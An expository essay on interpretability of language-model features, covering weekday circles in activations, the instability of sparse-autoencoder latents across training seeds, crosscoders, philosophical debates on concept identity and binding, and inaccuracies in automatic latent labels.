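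Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards the previous or next one, as though the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

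Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even.

The days of the week seem to be one two-dimensional feature with seven values. Counting them as seven unrelated features would leave out their shared plane and their order, both of which help to predict what steering does. But calling the feature a continuous quantity would imply values between the days, which the model doesn't seem to use. A possible exception is the word "weekend", which Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues tested only the names of days, so their results don't cover this case. They also caution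 that low sensitivity around a point may not reliably show that the model treats the point as a distinct state.

### Later layers may not use the circle

Engels and colleagues showed that the circle affects the models' answers. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. This changed the answers to weekday sums almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

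In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions with ordinary addition, rather than, say, rotating three steps around the circle to add three days. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they transferred the relevant part of the activation into an unrelated addition problem, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114. The sum appears at layer 18, but the circle for the answer can't be reliably found at that position until layers 22 to 25.

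The two findings are compatible. Moving a point on the circle changes which day or month the model starts from, whatever method it then uses to add. The circle can therefore be a single feature of the input even if the model does its arithmetic on something else. Feucht and colleagues found that the model does this arithmetic using other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which it also uses for ordinary addition. Someone counting features by role would count these other circles at layer 18 and the weekday circle elsewhere.

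### Artefacts of the prompts

Researchers usually find a curve by varying one word in a fixed sentence, so anything else that changes with the word can contribute to the curve's shape. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) states that its method requires the value of the concept to be independent of everything else that varies in the input. Templates can easily violate this assumption. Bhalla and colleagues studied temperature with sentences of the form "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and age with sentences that differ only in someone's age. Either curve could partly reflect the size of the number. Describing temperatures in words, or putting the same numbers in sentences about prices, would help to separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the number's size.

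Gupta and colleagues ran another check on natural text, using excerpts from web pages that ended in the name of a day. The activations for each day were so scattered that they filled much of the space between days, which could be mistaken for a continuous ring. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the surrounding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days in the same way.

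### Whether these shapes are manifolds

In mathematics, a smooth manifold looks flat around every point when viewed closely enough. Seven separate points don't form a curve, and a cone isn't a smooth manifold because of its tip. Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", and consider it an open question whether real representations fit the strict definition. More data from the same seven words won't settle the question, since a smooth curve can pass through any seven points.

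Whether the points form a smooth curve affects claims about values between the observed ones, but not the count of features. Either way, latents can share a plane that doesn't reduce to simpler parts, and later layers can respond to positions in that plane. Weekdays are a poor test of smoothness because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues suggest trying colour, which does have intermediate values.

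## Matching features across training runs, layers and models

If the days of the week are one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, researchers should be able to find that feature again with a second SAE, and perhaps in a second model. To recognize it as the same feature, they need a standard of sameness that works between spaces with different axes. Philosophers were already arguing about such a standard in the 1990s.

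### Concepts as positions

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that having a concept means occupying a certain position in a network's activation space. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes how the proposal developed. In Churchland's early examples, each axis stood for a property. A colour, for instance, was a point whose three coordinates gave its strength in three ranges of wavelength. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that we can compare concepts across two networks this way only if the networks have the same axes. Brains differ in their wiring and number of neurons, so we can't compare two positions until we know which axis of one space corresponds to which axis of the other, and the original problem of matching concepts recurs as a problem of matching axes.

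In 1998 Churchland replied that the axes don't matter, because a point's content depends on where it lies relative to the other points. Suppose that a network sorts faces into four families. The average activations for the families are the corners of a solid, and a second network has the same concepts if its four averages form a solid of the same shape. Churchland proposed comparing each edge AB of the first solid with the corresponding edge A′B′ of the second:

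similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

This formula is sensitive to size as well as shape. If every edge of the second solid is twice as long, the score is only 0.67.

Churchland preferred a method that had been tested in experiments. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, ran the same inputs through two networks, measured the distance between every pair of activations in each, and correlated the two lists of distances. Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging either space leaves the result unchanged, and the networks can have different numbers of neurons. They trained small networks to recognise five colours from the light that surfaces reflect. Townsend reports that networks with three to ten hidden neurons had correlations of about 0.9 with one another but only about 0.3 with their inputs, so they had not just copied a structure already in the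 data.

### Similar in what respect?

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that the axes Laakso and Cottrell compared are neurons, whereas the question was about concepts. Two people might agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but the second might also rank things by how animate they are and consider rocks more animate than turtles. The first person's space would fit exactly inside the second's, but it is doubtful that they would have the same concept of a rock.

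They also argue that similarity can't replace identity. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. Any two things are similar in some respect, and whether that respect matters depends on what we want to explain.

The first objection is correct that Laakso and Cottrell's method compares vehicles, but it compares them on a shared set of inputs, so it also tests whether two networks group and arrange those inputs alike. What it can show about content therefore depends on the inputs used. Suppose one network outputs 1 for red things and 0 for everything else, and another does the same for round things. The correlation between the two networks' distances is 1 on any collection of red circles and blue squares, but −0.5 on a set of one red circle, one red square, one blue circle and one blue square.

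Even on a suitable domain, a high correlation between networks can come mostly from their having learned the same categories. Townsend trained networks to recognise ten people from eight photographs of each. Among networks with 5 to 25 hidden neurons, the correlation over all photographs averaged 0.83. When he compared only the average activation for each person, which is what Churchland's theory is about, the correlation was 0.07. The networks all grouped photographs of the same person together, as they were trained to, but had almost nothing in common in which people they represented as similar.

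The two figures are compatible. Of the 3,160 pairs of photographs, 280 show the same person. Suppose that those pairs are at distance 0, and that pairs showing different people are at an average distance of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and that their distances vary independently in the two networks. The overall correlation is then about 0.84, although the networks arrange the ten people in unrelated ways. In Townsend's networks with 80 hidden neurons, however, the averages did agree, with a correlation of 0.81.

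Later measures also compare how two systems arrange the same inputs. Neuroscientists use one of them, representational similarity analysis (RSA), to compare brains with one another and with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that RSA has produced contradictory findings about whether deep networks see as primates do, because researchers drew conclusions about mechanism from similarity alone. Machine learning researchers more often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), but The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods".

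All these measures give one score for a whole layer, so they don't show whether a particular latent, such as one labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", exists in another dictionary.

### Matching latents one by one

Researchers have four common ways of matching individual latents:

- *Maximum cosine similarity.* For each latent in the first SAE, take the latent in the second whose decoder direction is most similar. Several latents can have the same partner.
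- *Hungarian matching.* Give every latent a different partner, choosing the pairs so that their total similarity is as high as possible. The name comes from the algorithm that finds the best assignment.
- *Encoder and decoder agreement.* Match the latents twice, once by the encoder weights that determine when they fire and once by the decoder directions they add. Count a match only if both give the same partner.
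- *Activation correlation.* Run both dictionaries on the same text and correlate the latents' activations. This also works between models whose activation spaces have no directions in common.

Maximum cosine similarity and Hungarian matching differ most when one dictionary contains duplicates. Suppose that the first SAE has two latents for commas, and the second has one, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to both. Maximum cosine similarity matches both latents to it, so their average similarity is 0.95. Hungarian matching pairs it with only one of them and matches the other to a remaining latent, perhaps with a similarity of 0.1, which lowers the average to 0.53. In practice the choice has mattered little. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replaced one rule with the other in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98 per cent.

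A high activation correlation is also ambiguous, because it depends on the text used to measure it. Latents for hearts and for kidneys would correlate strongly on a biology textbook in which every chapter covers both organs, but much less on a collection of love songs.

### Cosine similarity depends on the inner product

Cosine similarity looks like a neutral measure of angle, but angles depend on how we scale the axes. Consider a layer of ReLU neurons. If we multiply one neuron's incoming weights by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3, the network computes exactly what it did before. Now take the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first coordinate belongs to that neuron. Before the change they are perpendicular. Afterwards they are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity is

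(3×3 − 1×1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8.

So a pair of latents can go from unrelated to well matched without any change in what the network does.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch made a more general version of this point in 2023, about a language model's output. The model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its final activation and a vector for that token. If we apply any invertible matrix A to the token vectors, and the inverse of its transpose to the activations, every score stays the same. Training on next tokens therefore gives no reason to prefer the angles before the change to the angles after it. They proposed choosing an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, as a word's gender and its language can. Under some assumptions, this can be written as

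⟨**u**, **v**⟩ = **u**ᵀΣ⁻¹**v**,

where Σ is the covariance of the token vectors. It amounts to rescaling the space until the token vectors vary equally in every direction, and then measuring angles as usual.

There is less freedom to stretch the space in the residual stream, because transformers repeatedly rescale activations by their ordinary length, which stretching would change. But that is a weak reason to think that ordinary angles reflect how later layers use two directions. A researcher who reports that latents match at a cosine similarity of 0.7 could repeat the calculation after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction. If the matches disappear, the claim that the latents are the same depends on how angles are measured, and the researcher needs to justify that choice.

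### Two runs in one plane

Even with a fixed inner product, latents can fail to match when the two SAEs have found the same thing. Suppose that two training runs each use a pair of perpendicular unit vectors to describe activations in a plane:

Run 1: (1, 0) and (0, 1)

Run 2: (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707)

The second pair spans the same plane as the first but is rotated by 45 degrees, so every latent's best match has a cosine similarity of 0.707. All the latents reappear in the other run at a threshold of 0.70, but none do at 0.75.

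To detect this, we can ask how well the second pair *together* rebuilds each direction from the first. For perpendicular unit vectors, the answer is the sum of the squared similarities. For (1, 0), the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the second pair rebuilds it perfectly. If the second run had found an unrelated plane at right angles to the first, the sum would be 0. (A real SAE would also need an offset to cover the plane, but this doesn't change the cosines.)

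Lowering the threshold is not a good solution, because matching within a tolerance isn't transitive. If a third run rotates the pair by another 45 degrees, its first latent points along (0, 1). That latent is perpendicular to run 1's first latent, although both match run 2's first latent at a threshold of 0.70.

As with the circle of weekdays, a particular pair of axes is correct only if later layers use those axes separately. Otherwise the feature is the whole plane, and the choice of axes is an arbitrary result of training.

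### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two Top-k SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents each. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed, the number that starts the random number generator used to set the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

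The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The latent assigned to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for such citations.

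To study the latents that don't reappear in other training runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-k SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they calculated the proportion of the other 95 SAEs that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. This proportion averaged about 0.75 but varied widely, with 52 per cent of latents reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent of them.

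The unstable latents mattered less. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions were more than three times as likely to mention a substring. Masking them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even with four times as many masked to compensate for their lower activity.

The unstable latents were not random, because those from different runs occupied nearly the same subspace even though their individual directions differed. This subspace is large, with an effective dimension about three fifths that of the whole space, so even a random subspace of that size would capture about three fifths of any direction on average. Stronger evidence is that the runs also agreed on smaller subspaces, made up of the directions along which the latents varied most.

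Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that features sharing a low-dimensional region are enough to cause instability. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found similar low-dimensional regions. As in the 45-degree example, but with more latents, SAEs could cover the same region with different sets of latents. Features that curve through several dimensions may allow the same freedom in a real model, though they don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

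They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, but far fewer latents were stable. Stability therefore reflects something about the trained model that a plausible description may not.

### More data, better matches

Dictionaries can differ because of the amount of training data as well as the seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data and compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" is the percentage of latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "strict match" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

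| Activations | Batch Top-k: same partner | Batch Top-k: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 | 85.3 | 47.3 |

Reconstruction quality hardly changed over the same range. With 5 million activations, it was already close to the reference's, although only one Batch Top-k latent in 45 had a strict match. Other scores, such as how well the latents could erase a subject from the model's knowledge, varied without a clear trend. An SAE can therefore be good enough for a task long before its individual latents are reproducible.

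The "same partner" columns are limited evidence that the dictionaries learned the same features. At 5 million activations, the average similarity between matched Batch Top-k decoder directions was only 0.45. One ReLU latent fired on medical terms, while its moderately similar partner fired on mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list also have the same position in both dictionaries, such as latent 2782 and latent 2782. With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same initial weights. If so, some of the agreement may come from those shared weights, and different seeds would give lower figures.

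Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same latents as the data grow, provided that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same latents. The second condition fails for the rotated pairs if both describe the plane equally well, and no amount of data would then make the runs agree. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the share of unstable latents fell as they increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

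### Should researchers require consistency?

Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think this gives up too early. They want researchers to report consistency routinely, and propose measuring it by the average similarity after Hungarian matching:

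PW-MCC = (1/*m*) × the largest possible total of |cos(**a**ᵢ, **b**ⱼ)| over one-to-one pairs

Here *m* is the number of latents in each dictionary, and **a**ᵢ and **b**ⱼ are their decoder directions. Top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80.

Song and colleagues argue theoretically that sparsity can make a dictionary unique. If no two different sets of at most *k* active latents can produce the same activation, and two SAEs reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset perfectly, then they must have the same latents, apart from order and scale. The dataset in the theorem has *k* × C(*m*, *k*)² examples, where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* latents from *m*. For 16 latents with three active at a time, that is 940,800 examples. This many aren't always necessary, since a toy experiment of this size by Song and colleagues recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000.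 But real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and features that share a plane violate the uniqueness condition, because any direction in a plane is a combination of two others. The theorem is therefore compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' 20 unstable features.

Many latents could also be orphans despite the score of 0.80. If 78 per cent of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.1, the average would still be 0.80. The score also uses absolute values, so two latents with opposite decoder directions count as a perfect match even though one adds what the other removes. Reporting the whole distribution is more informative. When Song and colleagues grouped latents by how often they fired, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. Someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour should therefore expect less consistency than the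 average suggests.

Song and colleagues found that Top-k SAEs were more consistent than ReLU ones, while the other three groups found the opposite. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 1 per cent of ReLU latents were unstable, against 5 to 12 per cent for Top-k, but the ReLU SAEs generally reconstructed the activations less well. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many latents that almost never fired, which lowered their average consistency. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each kind of SAE by how consistent the results were, so their figures show what is attainable and may be higher than a typical user would get.

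Song and colleagues answer several objections. One is that features are only a pragmatic decomposition, and they reply that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. Another is that too much concern with stability would hold back exploration. They agree that a single run is fine for exploring, but say it isn't enough to verify that a model is safe. Both answers seem right, because labels that apply to only one training run can't accumulate into shared knowledge, and a safety case shouldn't depend on which random seed was used in training.

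A stronger objection is that latents can be consistent across seeds and still be wrong. In the example of the red and blue eggs and cubes, SAEs trained from different seeds could all learn the same dictionary of four objects and score perfectly on consistency, even if the network computes with colour and shape. Consistency across seeds rules out accidents of initialisation, but not biases that all the runs share. Comparing different kinds of SAE would expose some of these biases, and intervening on the network would expose more.

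Inconsistency between runs can also help researchers choose which latents to keep. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Researchers who can't train many SAEs could at least train a second one and check whether it also contains the latents they want to write about.

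### From one layer to the next

Features are easiest to match across layers in the residual stream. A direction that an early layer writes there stays in place unless a later layer changes it, so it makes sense to compare decoder directions from adjacent layers. Neurons in different layers don't share coordinates in this way, so activation correlation is a better way to match them.

Nikita Balagansky and colleagues used Hungarian matching to align SAE latents between adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models, with good results. However, the Google DeepMind team that trained those SAEs told Paulo and Belrose that all of the SAEs started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the good results depend on the shared seed, since latents that start in the same direction may end up close together partly for that reason.

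Comparing features between layers requires a baseline for how well latents match within a layer when only the seed changes. Suppose that 75 per cent of latents reappear in a second SAE on the same layer, and 60 per cent have a match in an SAE with a different seed on the next layer. Changing the seed alone leaves 25 per cent unmatched, so most of the 40 per cent unmatched between layers are not evidence that the model changed its features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that matches with the next layer occurred mainly among stable latents, those that reappear when the seed changes, as one would expect if unstable latents rarely have a match in another layer.

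Matching features between layers does not settle how many features there are. If a direction for "French text" appears unchanged in layers 5 to 12, we could count eight vehicles with the same content, or one vehicle that persists through the residual stream. Counting one is better if the later layers only pass the direction on. If layer 9 erases the direction and writes it again, we have more reason to count two vehicles.

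### Crosscoders

Instead of training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary for several layers or models at once. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced such a dictionary, the crosscoder, in 2024. To compare a base model A with a chat model B made from it by further training, a crosscoder reads the activations of both on the same text and computes a single list of latents **z**. Each latent has two decoder directions, **d**ᵢᴬ and **d**ᵢᴮ, one for each model. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

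‖**x**ᴬ − **x̂**ᴬ‖² + ‖**x**ᴮ − **x̂**ᴮ‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ(‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖)

A shared latent is a single latent by construction, so no matching is necessary. Each latent has one decoder direction per model. If the directions have similar lengths, the latent is shared, and if one length is close to zero, the latent appears to be exclusive to the other model. Latents exclusive to the chat model are especially interesting because they might show what the further training added.

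In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed that the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make shared features look exclusive to one model, an effect they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 0.2 to the base model's activations and one of length 1 to the chat model's. If the latent fires at strength 1 and the penalty has weight λ, the loss is lowest when each decoder vector's length is the true length minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.5, the length is 0 for the base model and 0.75 for the chat model. The feature therefore looks new in the chat model, although the base model already had it in a weaker form.

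The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even if the feature is equally strong in both models. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 adds 2λ to the loss each time it fires at strength 1. Two exclusive latents that fire together, one for each model, add λ each, for the same total, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, so a single feature can appear as one that the chat model gained and another that the base model lost.

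Minder, Dumas and colleagues use one test to check for both problems. They take an apparently exclusive latent's direction in the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations when the latent fires. If the feature is really new, the best multiple is near zero. In the shrinkage example it would be about 0.2, if the direction is the same in both models and no other feature interferes. They applied the test to crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found that many latents that had looked exclusive to the chat model were also present in the base model.

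They found fewer such errors when they replaced the L1 penalty with Batch Top-k, where a decoupled pair takes up two active-latent slots and a shared latent takes up one. Some of the latents that still seemed specific to the chat model were plausible products of chat training. These fired on false information, personal questions to the model, and different kinds of requests that it refuses.

Crosscoders also start from random weights, so the results on seeds are relevant to them too. Before claiming that chat training created a feature, researchers should train a second crosscoder from a different seed. They should check that the same latent appears, that it still looks exclusive to the chat model, and that the base model's activations don't contain it in a rotated form, spread over several other latents.

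## Putting a network's features into words

A latent that reappears in every training run still needs a label before anyone can use it in an explanation. Most labels are short phrases, such as "mentions of coffee", that divide up the world as a language does, and the network may divide it differently. A label is too fine if it separates inputs that the network represents in the same way, and too coarse if it covers several states that the network represents differently. Both mistakes are easy to make because words and activations carry meaning very differently.

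### Sense and reference

Frege observed that "the morning star is the morning star" is trivial, while "the morning star is the evening star" reports a discovery in astronomy. Both names stand for Venus, so if a name meant only the object it stands for, the two sentences would mean the same. Frege therefore distinguished an expression's reference, the object, from its sense, the way the expression presents that object. According to *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024), anyone who understands two expressions with the same sense can tell from that understanding alone that they refer to the same thing, whereas finding out that two expressions with different senses share a referent adds to our knowledge.

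Frege also applied the distinction to whole sentences. According to *Frege on the reference of sentences* (2024), he required a sentence's reference to stay the same when we replace one of its parts with another that has the same reference. "The morning star is a planet" stays true if we replace "the morning star" with "the evening star", and Frege concluded that a sentence refers to its truth value. All true sentences then have the same reference, so any difference in their meanings must be a difference in sense.

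Two sentences can be true in exactly the same circumstances and still differ in meaning. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there is no largest prime number" are both true in every possible world, but a child can believe the first without having heard of primes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions two views of propositions, the things that sentences express and people believe. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, the two sentences express the same one, but if it is a structure made of concepts, they express different ones, because only the second contains the concept of a prime.

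### Sentences have parts

Words are discrete, and we can reuse them. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris. Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, take this example from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks. The inference works only if "rabbits" means exactly the same thing in both sentences.

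An activation can contain a little of a feature or a lot, and it doesn't come divided into words. Researchers interpret its position partly by its distance from other positions, and that position also depends on context. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, points out that a transformer represents "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play", which a dictionary would list as two meanings. But the representation will also differ slightly between two sentences about children playing, and the activations don't show how large a difference must be to count as a new meaning.

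Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this kind of representation can't explain the *systematicity* of thought. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if thoughts have constituents, since the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network without constituents could learn to represent one and not the other, so it would be a coincidence if every such network that represented one also represented the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have constituents, and processes that respond to their arrangement, but said that it would then merely implement a traditional symbolic system. For labelling a network's features, whether it has constituents that a label could name matters more than whether we call it symbolic.

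### Binding a duck to a role

The simplest way to combine two features is to add their vectors, but the sum loses information about how the features are arranged. In an example from *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), adding the vectors for a duck and a capybara gives the same sum whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara is perched on the duck.

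In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying instead. Each object, or filler, gets a vector, and so does each role it can play. The two are bound by their outer product, a grid that contains every number in the first vector multiplied by every number in the second. Suppose that the vectors are

duck = (1, 0), capybara = (0, 1)

top = (0.6, 0.8), bottom = (−0.8, 0.6)

We bind each animal to its role and add the two grids:

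| Scene | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on capybara | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Capybara on duck | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The scenes now have different representations. To find out which animal is on top, we multiply each row by the vector for "top" and add up the products. For the first scene, this gives

(0.6×0.6 + 0.8×0.8, −0.8×0.6 + 0.6×0.8) = (1, 0),

which is the duck. The same calculation gives (0, 1), the capybara, for the second scene. A network that can build one of these grids has everything it needs to build the other, so systematicity is no longer a coincidence.

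A follower of Fodor could object that the duck's vector is not literally part of the grid, the way the word "duck" is part of a sentence, because we recover it only by multiplying. I think the answer depends on whether the network's later layers perform that multiplication and act on the result. If they do, the duck's vector has its own effects on processing. Otherwise, the constituent exists only in the researcher's analysis.

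Binding two vectors of length *n* this way takes *n*² numbers, or almost 17 million when *n* is 4,096. Later schemes compress the result back to length *n*, which introduces some error. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that binding could hide features from researchers. If 1,000 features can each pair with any other, there are about a million possible combinations, and one such as "inspiring architecture" may be too rare for an SAE to find even if both of its parts are common.

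Transformers could more easily use a cheaper method, in which two fixed matrices A and B mark the roles:

**r** = A**x** + B**y**

Each matrix moves features into its own set of directions, or slot. A concept then has one direction in each slot, and Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates *echo features*. An SAE would probably list them as separate latents, and an automatic labeller could easily give them the same name, though they might have different effects. For example, a model could represent both that the current word is toxic and that the previous one was, and rely mostly on the first when choosing the next word. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets attention as a soft form of binding, but only where the vectors for different roles are nearly perpendicular and attention concentrates on a few tokens.

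### Slots and identifiers in language models

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found something close to these slots in Qwen3-32B. They gave the model descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience, and trained probes on the activations. While the model read about one character, the probes could recover that character's trait and the previous character's. The probe weights for the current and previous characters' traits were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so the model stores "this character is brave" and "the last character was brave" in different directions.

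The two slots represent traits differently. If one were a rotated copy of the other, any two traits would be equally similar in both, but the correlation between the slots' trait similarities was only 0.34. The model also uses the slots differently. It draws on the previous-character slot to answer "who came after Alice?", but not "is anyone in the story tall?", even though a probe can decode the answer from that slot. The label "tall" is therefore too coarse for this model, because it covers two states with different functions.

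Most models that Bogdan and Lindsey tried also failed on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which one token has to represent two relationships. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them, so newer models may bind in other ways.

Language models can also bind by reference. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2023 that models tag an entity and its attribute with matching vectors, much as a database links two records by a shared ID number. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes testing this by subtracting the average vector for the first ID, adding the average for the second, and checking whether the model now gives the other entity's attribute. IDs are probably not the whole mechanism, since *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found separate positional, lexical and reflexive signals. An ID is awkward to label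 because it only has to differ from the other IDs in the same text. It has a precise role, but there may be no property of the world for a label to name.

Finding constituents is also easier than showing that a network uses them. Lovering and Pavlick trained probes on image models' representations of 18 invented classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of outline. The probes recognised the same constituent in new combinations, and removing one constituent left the others readable. But removing a constituent did not change the models' predictions in the way expected if the models depended on it. The classes were simple conjunctions, in which order makes no difference, so the tests would not distinguish the duck on the capybara from the capybara on the duck.

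### Do language models inherit senses?

"Morning star" and "evening star" appear in different sentences, so training on text tends to make a model represent them differently, whether or not it has learned that both are Venus. The model picks up differences in wording almost automatically, but it has to learn that two expressions refer to the same thing. Chalmers notes, for example, that edits to a model's stored facts can affect "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

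Ohmer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, gave the same answers to questions with the same meaning. They had the model translate or paraphrase each question itself, so that the versions were equivalent by its own standard. They then compared its answers with each other rather than with the correct answers. For example, a model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and "Marrakesch" in German is wrong both times but consistent. GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent, even about simple facts, and follow-up tests suggested that how well it understood the task depended on the wording. We can't infer from this result how today's models would perform, but the same procedure can be used to test any of them.

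However, consistency is not always correct. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Contexts such as "Lois believes that…" are called *referentially opaque*, because swapping names with the same reference can change whether the sentence is true. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) proves that a language with such contexts can't give every expression the same meaning in every context if the meanings of sentences depend only on the meanings of their parts. The language models it tested did not represent referential opacity well.

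A good test of sense therefore needs both sentences about an object and sentences about what someone believes of it. Swapping "evening star" for "morning star" should not change a model's answer about whether the object is a planet, but it should be able to change the answer about what someone who had never connected the two names believed. The same swaps can help to label a latent. "The morning star" is too fine a label for a latent that responds equally to both names and to "Venus", while "Venus" is too coarse for a latent that responds to just one of the two names.

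### The coffee latents

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* shows how inaccurate automatic labels can be. The study used published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents per layer. Another language model had labelled the latents from text that activated them, and more than 150 labels mentioned coffee. The table compares some of the study's labels with what the latents responded to.

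| Layer | Automatic label | What activated the latent |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Coffee words in English, German and Japanese, with or without context |
| 18 | "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| 29 | "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
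| 18 | "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | "Exposure" in any context, including photography |
| 15 | "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Nearly 97 per cent of all tokens |

The first label is good. The latent responds in three languages, so it seems to track something more abstract than a word. The last three labels are too fine because each describes a distinction, such as the one between coffee and coffins, that the latent doesn't make.

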